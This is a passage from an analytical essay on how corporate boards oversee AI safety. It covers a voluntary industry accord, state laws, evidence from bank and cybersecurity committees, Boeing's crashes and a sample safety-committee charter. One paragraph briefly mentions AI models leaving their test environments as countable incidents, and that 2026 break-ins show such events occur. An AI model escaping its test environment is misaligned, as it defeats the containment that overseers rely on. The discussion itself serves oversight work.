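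The same article lists what the Accord lacks: qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence, testing methods and any requirement to publish the results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. The company will usually choose and pay its auditor. The Accord also does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards, so the firms will set the standards that apply to them.

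The lack of standards seems to be the most serious gap. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in every thousand of a model's actions, and the monitoring does that, an auditor could report that the control works. The committee would have to ask for itself whether that is enough.

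Others object to self-regulation altogether. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, called the technology companies' past attempts at it "a proven failure" in an interview with ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, argues that the signatories already do everything in the Accord, so it would cost them little if Congress made it law, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new teams and auditors. The worry about competitors is reasonable, since the signatories themselves wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the claim that nothing in the Accord is new goes too far. Every signatory may well have safety staff and commission outside tests, but the fourth layer would be a real change for a company like Google, whose published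 process never requires safety findings to reach Alphabet's directors.

Breaking the pledge could still have legal consequences. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes both efforts). A company that publicly promises independent audits and then doesn't commission them might face a claim that it deceived its customers. Nobody seems to have tested that argument against the Accord yet.

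Directors' own legal exposure changes too. A working committee with regular reports would give them most of what Blue Bell's board lacked. But if an auditor reported that a safeguard didn't work, they would also have the kind of knowledge that nobody could prove SolarWinds' directors had, so they would need to record their response.

### The rules side by side

The four rules and pledges in the table below cover what directors should hear and oversee, but none gives the board a vote on whether to release a model. Each company chooses who makes that decision. Under California's law, staff reports go to the directors generally, while the Accord's reports go to a committee. At a company subject to both, directors outside the committee could therefore read an employee's complaint about a safeguard without seeing the audit of that safeguard. A board could avoid this by giving the committee's papers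 to every director. Illinois is absent from the table because its audits do not begin until 2028.

| Rule or pledge | Who must comply | What must reach the board | By when | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold with more than $500 million in revenue | Anonymous reports from safety staff, with the company's responses | At least every quarter | Up to $1 million per violation |
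| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Nothing, according to the governor's announcement | Law takes effect 1 January 2027; incident reports go to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it; the AI Act also applies to those that don't | Assurance that risk management works, which may go to another independent body instead | No fixed date for reports to the board | None under the Code; breaking the AI Act can cost 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
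| The Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Reports from the teams running the controls and from internal and external auditors | Companies "will aim" for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | No penalty |

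## Learn from board oversight of earlier technology risks

The companies that signed the Accord promised to create board committees, presumably because they expect such committees to make AI safer. Researchers have looked for a similar effect in banking and cybersecurity and found mixed results. Having a committee seems to matter less than whether its members understand the risk and whether the company wanted a committee in the first place. Even the better studies don't clearly show that the board caused the difference.

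### Banks and the financial crisis

Banks are useful to study because the stock market prices their losses every day and because Congress forced some of them to change their boards.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. It scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year. Four of the score's six parts measured the standing of the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank, for example by whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives. Only two measured the board, by whether its risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance and whether that committee met more often than average.

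They compared the scores with *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks whose scores before the crisis were one standard deviation higher (a moderately large difference) had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over 1995–2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. This benefit is modest, since the average loss on those worst days was 4.7% and a score one standard deviation higher went with a loss of roughly 4.1% to 4.4%.

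It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from directors. When Ellul and Yerramilli measured the board and the chief risk officer separately, the quality of board oversight seemed to explain most of why tail risk was lower during the crisis. But when they compared each bank with itself in other years over the longer period, neither measure on its own had a statistically significant link with tail risk.

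Cautious banks may also choose both safer loans and stronger risk managers, in which case the risk managers explain less of the lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. A bank doesn't control what its peers do, so the prediction should not reflect its own taste for risk. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. This makes it more likely that strong risk managers reduce tail risk, although banks of similar size may have had other things in common that affected their later losses.

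The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) compared banks that had to make these changes with large banks that already complied, before and after the law. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it. If committees reduce risk, the banks that had to add one should have become safer relative to the others.

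*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found little evidence that mandatory risk committees made banks safer. Across 120 versions of the analysis, with measures that included share-price volatility and bad loans, risk was significantly lower in 3%, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. The Act changed much else about banking at the same time, so the effect of the committees is hard to isolate. A board that trusts its risk information may also sensibly decide to take more risk, so unchanged risk does not prove that a committee was useless. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who expects a mandatory committee to make a company safer.

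Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*. They also found no reduction in risk at banks that the Act forced to adopt a committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily had lower risk, especially when its members had more expertise in risk. When half the members of a voluntary committee had such expertise, bad loans were lower by 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of only 0.5% at banks with committees. However, banks with voluntary committees had more volatile share prices despite their lower tail risk, and large banks that had a committee in 2006 came through the crisis no better than those without one.

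The researchers also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees at financial companies, including 14 at banks. The chairs said they went directly to the chief risk officer for information, and Stulz and colleagues conclude that they actively monitor management. However, few chairs would be likely to say that their own committee simply approves what management proposes. They rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 meant never. They also estimated that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, which left less for risks that no regulator had asked about.

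### Cybersecurity, where few directors are experts

Cybersecurity resembles AI safety more closely than banking does, because it is technical and changes quickly, and few directors have worked in it. *Inexpert Supervision* (2025), a study in *Management Science*, examined 1,000 randomly selected American public companies. Fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all the companies disclosed having a financial expert.

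The researchers then interviewed 20 directors, some of them cybersecurity experts, and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on cybersecurity. Non-expert directors were generally conscientious. They put cybersecurity on the agenda, received reports and questioned the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting the company's systems. But most of the experts said these directors' questions were often superficial ("How are we doing?") or prompted by the news ("Could that happen to us?"). Some boards relied on the security officer to teach them how to oversee that officer's own work.

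Experts and security chiefs thought executives commonly filter what they tell the board. Non-expert directors worried about this less and were less able to detect it. They also believed their oversight was adequate, so boards may be poor judges of their own oversight.

The study did not measure whether expert boards suffered fewer attacks, and most of the people who said expertise matters were experts themselves. The evidence that security chiefs filter reports is more convincing because it came from security chiefs, who have little to gain from saying so.

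Studies that count data breaches disagree about whether expert boards prevent them. *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank's doctoral dissertation, covers 70,606 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. Companies with technology committees or technically experienced directors mostly had more breaches, which Frank attributes to many companies making these changes after an attack. When she compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies such as industry, companies had fewer breaches in years when they had a cybersecurity committee. This comparison is fairer, but a company that creates a committee often hires more security staff and buys better software in the same year, which could also explain the decrease.

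*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous working paper, reports a more favourable result. It compared the breaches that American public companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021 with the share of their directors who had a degree related to information technology. Companies with a larger share of these directors had fewer breaches, particularly breaches that exploit human mistakes, such as phishing (tricking staff into revealing passwords). They also lost fewer records and less money when they did have a breach.

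To separate cause from effect, the researchers used state laws that require companies to disclose breaches. Those laws changed the local supply of directors with technical degrees, so some companies could recruit them more easily for reasons unrelated to their own security. The weakness is that disclosure laws could also affect security directly, since a company that must disclose its breaches has more reason to prevent them.

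The paper's explanation of how these directors help is less persuasive. The directors did not lead companies to spend more on technology. The researchers argue that the directors improved security culture, which the study measured by how much attention a company's annual report gave to cybersecurity. That attention can increase without staff becoming more careful.

Expertise among executives may matter at least as much. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches between 2005 and 2017 at companies whose chief executives had technical expertise. Boards choose the chief executive, so directors who know little about security could still improve it by appointing someone who does.

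### Digital expertise and profits

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied whether companies perform better when their boards understand new technology. Woerner and her co-authors call a board "digitally savvy" if a critical mass of its directors understand, from experience and education, how emerging technologies will affect business over the next decade. In 2019 they found that 24% of US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had such boards. Those companies outperformed their industries by about 30% on several measures, as Weill, Woerner and colleagues (2025) recall in *Digitally Savvy Boards*.

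By 2024 the advantage had gone. *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, found that 72% of large companies had digitally savvy boards by the 2019 definition, but only 26% had boards that were savvy about AI and other recent technologies. The companies in that 26% had a return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average. *Three Insights for the Week*, a newsletter that summarised the research, reported that the sample was 2,788 companies and that the other 74% averaged 3.8 points below their industry average.

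Weill and colleagues interpret this to mean that digital knowledge became so common that it stopped giving companies an advantage, and AI knowledge took its place. But the same numbers could also arise because successful companies adopt new technology early and find it easier to recruit directors who know about it. The newest expertise would then always be associated with high profits, even if it did not contribute to them. Comparing companies with their industry average does not rule this out.

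### What Boeing's directors saw

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their oversight duty. Because *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery took the shareholders' account as true, as in Blue Bell's case.

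According to that account, the directors heard very little about safety before the first crash. No board committee was responsible for the safety of Boeing's planes, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Boeing's engineers and managers had their own procedures for reviewing safety problems, but these had no link to the board. Most of what directors heard about the 737 MAX concerned production, cost and competition with Airbus. Blue Bell's directors had similarly heard little about listeria.

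Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. In mid-November, newspapers reported that Boeing had not told airlines about the software, and Muilenburg assured the board that the plane was safe. The board first discussed the crash on 23 November, in an optional telephone call. In February the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

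Zurn let the main claims against the directors proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board set up no system for overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and that it ignored warnings between the two crashes. Management had sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but Zurn did not think a board could leave it to management to decide when to raise the subject. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no court ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty.

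A more active board might not have prevented the second crash. American regulators also let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first one, and they knew more about aircraft than most of the directors did. But the directors had more than four months to ask why one faulty sensor could bring down a plane, and whether the fleet should fly before Boeing changed the software. Because they postponed their own investigation, they had to rely on management for the answers.

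### The safety committee and the door plug

In 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safe design, development and manufacture of the company's products. The settlement later required Boeing to add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. These changes included much of what a critic of the old board would have asked for.

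On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit the airline did not need. Federal investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair some rivets, and the company had no record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts had been put back.

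The accident shows that even a safety committee with relevant expertise is not enough to prevent a basic failure on the factory floor. The committee may still have prevented some accidents, since nobody knows how many Boeing would have had without it. Part-time directors can't check bolts themselves, but they can ask how often workers open a part without recording it and have someone outside the production team verify the answer.

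The next month, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to convene reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. This is more worrying for a board than the missing bolts, because if executives rate the company's safety culture more highly than employees do, a committee that hears mainly from executives will get an optimistic account, however often it meets.

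Boards that prevent accidents rarely leave such detailed evidence, because there is no lawsuit to reveal it. The closest example of success in this research is in *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, which found that companies tended to appoint more directors with technical degrees after a cyberattack, and that these appointments were associated with fewer later breaches. The improvement could be partly chance, since a company that has just had an unusually bad year will usually have a better one next, whoever joins its board. Companies probably also spend more on security after an attack, which could explain some of the improvement.

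### Why it is hard to show that boards cause safety

Good oversight can look harmful when companies adopt it after a failure. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* reports that companies that have had a breach are more likely to write responsibility for technology into their audit committee's charter. A comparison made only after such breaches would therefore associate better charters with worse security records. Boeing would look bad in a similar comparison because it created its board's safety committee after two fatal crashes.

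Researchers can check whether an expert's appointment or the company's problems came first, but a board may also appoint an expert because it expects problems. If a bank adds a risk specialist as it moves into riskier lending, its later losses will make the specialist look ineffective. Selection can also make experts look more effective than they are, because an expert with a reputation to protect may refuse to join a badly run company. That company would then have a poor safety record and no expert on its board, although the lack of expertise did not cause the record.

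Another problem is that breach studies can count only the breaches that companies discover and disclose. Suppose hackers break into two companies ten times each in a year. The company with a strong technology committee discovers and discloses eight of the intrusions, while the other discovers and discloses three. The first company would look much less secure in the public records.

*Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) found that companies with technology committees identify breaches faster, although the study had not yet ruled out other explanations. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with such committees report more breaches, mainly when the committee is new. A new committee may find problems that were already there, or the company may have created it because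 of them. The same paper found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee, but this reflects investors' opinion of committees, which could be wrong.

The most convincing way to establish the effect of committees would be to assign them to companies at random, but no company would accept this. Laws such as Dodd-Frank are the nearest substitute because they force a change on companies that did not choose it. However, a reluctant board may create a committee and give it little to do, in which case researchers would be measuring the effect of unwanted committees rather than good ones.

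### What carries over to AI

The evidence on expertise probably applies best to AI. In cybersecurity, directors without technical knowledge had trouble noticing what executives left out, and an AI company's safety case is at least as hard for an outsider to judge as a security report. The bank studies also suggest that a committee does more good when it has relevant expertise. Neither finding proves that an AI specialist on the board would prevent an accident, but adding one costs very little compared with what these companies spend on AI.

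The difference between voluntary and mandatory committees is harder to apply. The Accord is voluntary, but a chief executive who signs a pledge at the White House alongside competitors may want close supervision no more than a bank that waited for Dodd-Frank to require a committee. One sign is how the committee spends its time. If it spends most of its meetings confirming that the company has kept the Accord's promises, it will resemble the bank committees that spent half their time on regulation.

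The statistical methods carry over less well. Frank could compare companies because her data included more than a thousand breaches at American firms. No AI model has caused mass deaths, so researchers cannot compare the boards of companies that did and did not have such a disaster. A clean record over a short period is also weak evidence of safety. If six companies each had an independent 5% chance of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all six went ten years without one. Ten clean years would therefore not rule out a risk far higher than directors could reasonably accept.

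Boards can count smaller events, such as a model leaving its test environment, and ask how long staff took to notice and stop each one. The break-ins of 2026 show that such events happen. The count will be as hard to interpret as the number of data breaches, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents. A board that rewards management for a falling count could therefore encourage worse monitoring. The time between an incident and its discovery is harder to improve by monitoring less, although this measure also covers only incidents that someone eventually found.

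The harm from AI would also fall on different people. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses to a bank's shareholders, whom directors already have a duty to protect. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would own no shares in the company. A board could therefore manage the risk to the company's share price well and still accept far too much risk to everyone else.

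For the same reason, the MIT findings on profits are almost no evidence about safety. A company that skipped a month of dangerous-capability evaluations would save money and could start selling its model sooner, so its return on equity would rise unless something went wrong.

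## Choose which directors are responsible for AI safety

A board can assign AI safety to all its directors, an existing audit or risk committee, or a separate committee, or it can turn to an outside body for advice or rulings. A company that builds frontier models should probably leave the largest decisions to the full board but create a separate committee, because severe AI risks need more time than the full board can spare and other topics easily crowd them off an audit committee's agenda. But a new committee will achieve little if it hears only from executives, so its charter should give it other sources of information.

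### Who has the job now

Alphabet's full board oversees AI strategy and risk, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). In October 2025 the board also created a Risk and Compliance Committee for legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee met once that year, and its charter does not mention AI. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the audit committee.

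Meta divides the work between two board committees that it created in June 2025, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). The audit and privacy committee oversees product compliance, including for generative AI, cybersecurity and young users' well-being. The risk and strategy committee, which met twice by the end of 2025, reviews technology and product development and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. Neither committee's published list of responsibilities mentions dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

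Microsoft has given AI oversight to at least one board committee, according to investors who cited it as a model for Alphabet. Nvidia created a committee in November 2026 for national security and export controls, not the safety of AI models. Readers can check the latest proxy statement or prospectus and the committee charters for Amazon and for SpaceX, which owns xAI. A charter that refers only to "operational risks" doesn't make clear who is responsible for AI.

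None of the Accord's six signatories appears to have named its board committee by early December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported only a target date for the committees' first meetings.

### The full board

In 2026, investors led by the United Church of Canada's pension plan asked Alphabet to add AI to its audit committee's charter, mainly out of concern for users' human rights. The board recommended voting against the proposal. It said that all directors oversee AI because they discuss it regularly and extensively at full board meetings, and that AI affects too many kinds of risk for one committee to oversee.

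When directors approve tens of billions of dollars for data centres, they also help decide how powerful the next model will be. A separate safety committee could end up reviewing the consequences of a plan that everyone else has already accepted.

However, when ten people share a task, each can assume that someone else is doing it. Alphabet's ten directors also include Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, none of whom is independent. The independent directors meet without them around each regular board meeting, but they also have AI's commercial side to discuss. A full board that was failing to oversee AI safety could still look diligent, because its minutes might mention AI at every meeting. The failure would become visible only when a tester raised a concern in March and no director was responsible for asking in June what had happened to it.

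Alphabet has left the boundary between the board and its risk committee unclear, which makes it more likely that a warning about AI will go unanswered. The committee's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, excludes risks that the full board oversees directly. The board told shareholders that it oversees AI itself, but also that the committee helps with AI risks "as needed". If nobody acted on a warning, the committee and the other directors could each say that the other was responsible. A sentence in the charter assigning responsibility for AI risks would fix this.

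Alphabet will need to change how its board oversees AI anyway. About five months after the board called formal committee oversight unnecessary, Pichai signed the Accord, which commits Alphabet to an independent committee. The full board can't serve as that committee while it includes Pichai and the founders, who aren't independent.

### An audit or risk committee

Alphabet could keep its promise most quickly by making its Risk and Compliance Committee responsible for AI safety. Existing committees have independent members, and audit committees in particular are used to questioning outside auditors and checking that management has fixed a problem. For a company that mainly uses other firms' models, an existing committee is probably enough.

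At a frontier developer, committee members may not have time to oversee AI safety. Alphabet's audit committee met 13 times in 2025, and the same three directors make up the risk committee, whose charter requires at least four more meetings a year. Washington also chairs the pay committee, which met five times, so she could expect about 22 committee meetings a year without any added for AI safety. She is also president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce, a large software company.

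Another danger is that directors treat AI safety only as a matter of compliance. Meta lists generative AI under product compliance, and a committee that checks only whether products break rules could overlook a model that helps people make weapons, because there may be no rule against releasing it. Meta's other committee could also overlook such a model if it treats new models mainly as business opportunities. John Arnold sits on both committees and is well placed to notice risks that neither covers, but their published responsibilities don't assign him that job.

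An audit or risk committee that oversees AI poorly might receive a one-page chart that lists AI, marked green, alongside items such as a tax dispute and a privacy review. Its members would know that the company had a safety framework but would never have read a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### A dedicated committee, and Nvidia's example

Directors on a dedicated committee have time to learn about AI safety, and safety staff know which directors to contact. The main drawback is that other directors may stop paying attention. The committee can also become a formality, meeting four times a year, accepting the safety team's presentation without challenge and giving the board a two-sentence report. A committee is probably failing if it has never asked for another test or spoken to an engineer without an executive present.

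Nvidia's National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee is a useful model, although it deals with a different risk. Like Boeing's safety committee, it was a response to trouble. Nvidia announced it on 17 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls*, chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier, in circumstances that raised questions about oversight of the company's chip exports.

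The committee has three members, all independent directors. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, on day-to-day operations. The committee will meet at least quarterly, both with management and in executive session, which usually means without executives. It will also hire its own outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

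Direct reporting is the most valuable of these features. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. People inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Google may have had good reasons for the move, but if the head of that team had reported to a board committee, directors could have heard the objections firsthand.

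Nvidia's design has gaps. The teams still report to the chief executive for their daily work, and the announcement does not specify who can dismiss their leaders or cut their budgets. The committee's chair, Suzanne Nora Johnson, is a former lawyer and Goldman Sachs vice chairman who joined Nvidia's board only in July 2026. She also chairs Pfizer's audit committee and the University of Southern California's board of trustees (NDTV Profit, 2026). She will therefore depend heavily on the outside experts. An AI safety committee would need even more technical help, because export controls are at least set out in law.

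### A sample charter

The following charter adapts Nvidia's structure to AI safety. It borrows the provisions on access, advisers and investigations from Alphabet's risk committee.

1. **Purpose.** The committee oversees the risk of severe harm from the company's AI models, including models that only employees use. It remains responsible for this risk when the full board or another committee also discusses AI.
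2. **Members.** The board appoints at least three independent directors. At least one has technical experience of building or testing AI systems. No member has a substantial personal investment in another AI company.
3. **Staff.** The heads of safety testing and of the internal team that checks safety controls report directly to the committee. They report to the chief executive on day-to-day operations only. Management needs the committee's consent to appoint or dismiss them, or to cut their teams' budgets.
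4. **Meetings.** The committee meets at least once a quarter, and within three days if a member or either head of staff requests it. At every regular meeting, members speak to those two people without other executives present, and then meet alone.
5. **Experts.** The committee chooses its own technical and legal advisers. The company pays them, and only the committee can dismiss them.
6. **Information.** Members can see any record and question any employee. They receive full reports from testers and auditors, with summaries as an addition. Management informs the chair of serious incidents within a time that the committee sets.
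7. **Powers.** The committee can investigate any matter within its purpose, set a deadline for fixing a problem, and refer a planned release to the full board.
8. **Records.** The minutes record each warning, the members' questions and what they decided. Every director receives the minutes and papers. The board reviews this charter every year.

The first provision deals with the confusion at Alphabet, and the third goes further than Nvidia did. The committee would control only two appointments and two budgets, and the chief executive would still direct the teams' daily work. Executives might still object that a chief executive can't run a company without control over its staff. The board could instead require management to consult the committee rather than get its consent. The safety team would then have less protection, but directors would still learn of a change before it happened.

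The right to call a meeting at short notice matters because a company can finish testing a model and release it between two quarterly meetings. The fourth provision avoids the term "executive session" because a charter should specify who attends, and Alphabet uses the term both for private meetings with particular managers and for meetings with no managers.

### Outside advisers and decision-makers

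An outside body can look more independent than a committee of directors, but companies have found it difficult to set one up. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recounts that two of the appointments were controversial and that employees petitioned to have those members removed. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

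Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, kept its ethics board for three years. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. The resignations brought publicity but also removed most of the people who might have objected to the company's next plan. An advisory body is failing if it regularly learns of decisions only when the company announces them publicly.

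Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, way of making decisions, and resources. They use the term for a group that promotes ethical behaviour, not for a board of directors. Employees on an internal ethics board can get information more easily, but management can disband it. An external one is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. However, a company that ignored a binding decision would face at worst a claim for breach of contract, which a large company might be willing to pay.

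Minor rules can decide whether an ethics board works. If too many members must be present for a vote, it may be unable to act, and if it can meet only at the company's request, it can't respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues also argue that nobody should be able to remove members for their decisions. They suggest that an ethics board could receive reports from whistleblowers, and think its advice would have more effect if it could speak directly to a risk committee of the company's directors. They warn that staff may assess risks less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, a warning that applies equally to a committee of directors.

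Meta's Oversight Board has more power than Google's council or Axon's board had. It makes binding decisions about whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes similar bodies for frontier AI companies. These bodies would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world with fixed terms, and they would publish reasons for every decision. Companies would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice.

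Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, so they are defending their own institution. They report that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". That is the board's own count, and "in part" could mean anything from nearly all of a recommendation to very little of it.

The comparison with AI is also weaker than they suggest. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post months later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. An outside body for AI would have to rule before a release, perhaps within days. It might also be unable to publish its full reasons, because a detailed account of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it. The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on individual posts, and Meta can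 reject its recommendations on broader policy. Releasing a frontier model has far wider effects than a decision about one post, so companies would probably resist letting an outside body make that decision.

Outside bodies are therefore more useful to a board committee as a second source of information than as a replacement. Directors would still have a duty of oversight if an outside body existed, and a model would not be shown to be safe just because an adviser had raised no concerns. A shared body might also help with the lack of standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If that body produced a common standard, committees could compare their company's tests with it.

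### One expert or a generally literate board

Alphabet's board cited its technical and scientific depth as a reason not to change any charter. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's best-known prize. Frances Arnold is a professor of chemical engineering, bioengineering and biochemistry, which should help her judge whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build. But both sit on the nominating and governance committee, not the risk committee, whose members hold senior posts at two investment firms and at Salesforce. All directors may attend the risk committee's meetings, but Hennessy and Arnold have no duty to.

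An expert director is most useful for noticing what a report leaves out, which non-expert directors struggled to do in cybersecurity. But the other directors may stop thinking for themselves, and if the only expert is out of date or too friendly with the laboratory's managers, they may not notice. A board whose members all understand the basics is less vulnerable to one person's mistakes, but it could spend an hour on a test report without realising that the most important test is missing.

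The safety committee needs at least one expert, and preferably two who might disagree with each other. The other directors need to understand enough to follow a dispute between the experts and management. If the company can find only one suitable expert, the committee can get a second opinion from its outside advisers.

Boards can struggle to find experts without conflicts of interest, since the people who know the most about frontier AI often invest in it. For example, Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee, and his venture capital firm held a stake in WaveForms AI, which Meta bought in 2025. Meta's board considered this and decided it did not interfere with his independent judgment. Stock exchange rules focus on a director's ties to the company, so they would not exclude a director who would profit from faster AI development in general. A board that wants a more neutral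 expert could look for an academic or a retired researcher, and ask about their investments before appointing them.

### Whether the law should require a committee

The best argument for a legal requirement is that without one, a board can undo its own arrangements. The investors behind the Alphabet proposal pointed out that the company gave a committee formal oversight of civil and human rights in 2020, then removed that responsibility from the charters in October 2025. A board could likewise abolish an AI safety committee that had just delayed a profitable release. Shareholders may be unable to prevent this, particularly at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

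The best argument against requiring AI committees by law is the disappointing record of the risk committees that Dodd-Frank made American banks create. Legislators might also set the details before anyone knows which kind of committee works best for AI.

Meta's privacy arrangements suggest a more demanding requirement. Under an FTC order, members of its audit and privacy committee must meet independence and competence requirements beyond those of the stock exchange. The committee oversees the choice of an independent assessor, who reviews the company's privacy programme every two years. This arrangement gives directors evidence that doesn't come from management, though it doesn't prove that Meta's users have better privacy.

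A similar law for the largest AI developers seems worthwhile if it specifies who can serve on the committee, which reports members must receive, and who can dismiss the staff who write those reports. If it required only that a committee exist, a company could comply by renaming an existing one.

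## Check whether the board can overrule management

Even with expert members and full access to test results, a safety committee may be unable to stop the chief executive from releasing a dangerous model. Its power depends on what the company's governing documents let directors do and on who can replace those directors. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023, but he was back within five days.

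### Four powers and where to find them

If a board has the power to be informed, management must tell it certain things. If it has the power to review, directors see a planned decision and can object, but management can still go ahead. If it has the power to stop a release, management can't go ahead when the directors object. If management ignores the board, directors who have the power to dismiss the chief executive can do so as a last resort.

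A committee can stop a release if it must "approve" releases, but not if it only "reviews", "discusses" or "advises on" them.

Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board, so a majority of directors could vote to halt a release even if no company policy mentions that power. A committee could do so only if the board had given it that authority. The directors would also have to know about the release and meet in time, so a written approval rule helps mainly by making management wait for their decision.

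Most of the relevant documents are public. Listed American companies file their certificate of incorporation (the founding document) and bylaws (internal rules) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also file a prospectus before listing and a proxy statement before each annual meeting.

| Power | Where to look | What to look for | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Committee charter, safety framework | Events that management must report, with a deadline | Management decides what is serious enough to report |
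| To review | Committee charter, safety framework | A duty to show directors a planned release before the decision | No deadline, so the review can come after the release |
| To stop a release | Safety framework, committee charter, agreements with regulators | A rule that a release needs approval, or that directors can halt it | Directors learn of the release too late |
| To dismiss the chief executive | Bylaws on removing officers; certificate and proxy statement on electing directors | Who can remove the chief executive, and who can remove the directors | A shareholder can replace the board |

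A reader can test the documents by imagining that the safety team wants to delay a model by a month and the product team does not, then looking for the sentence that states who decides. If there isn't one, the chief executive probably decides.

### How 12% of the shares can carry 58% of the votes

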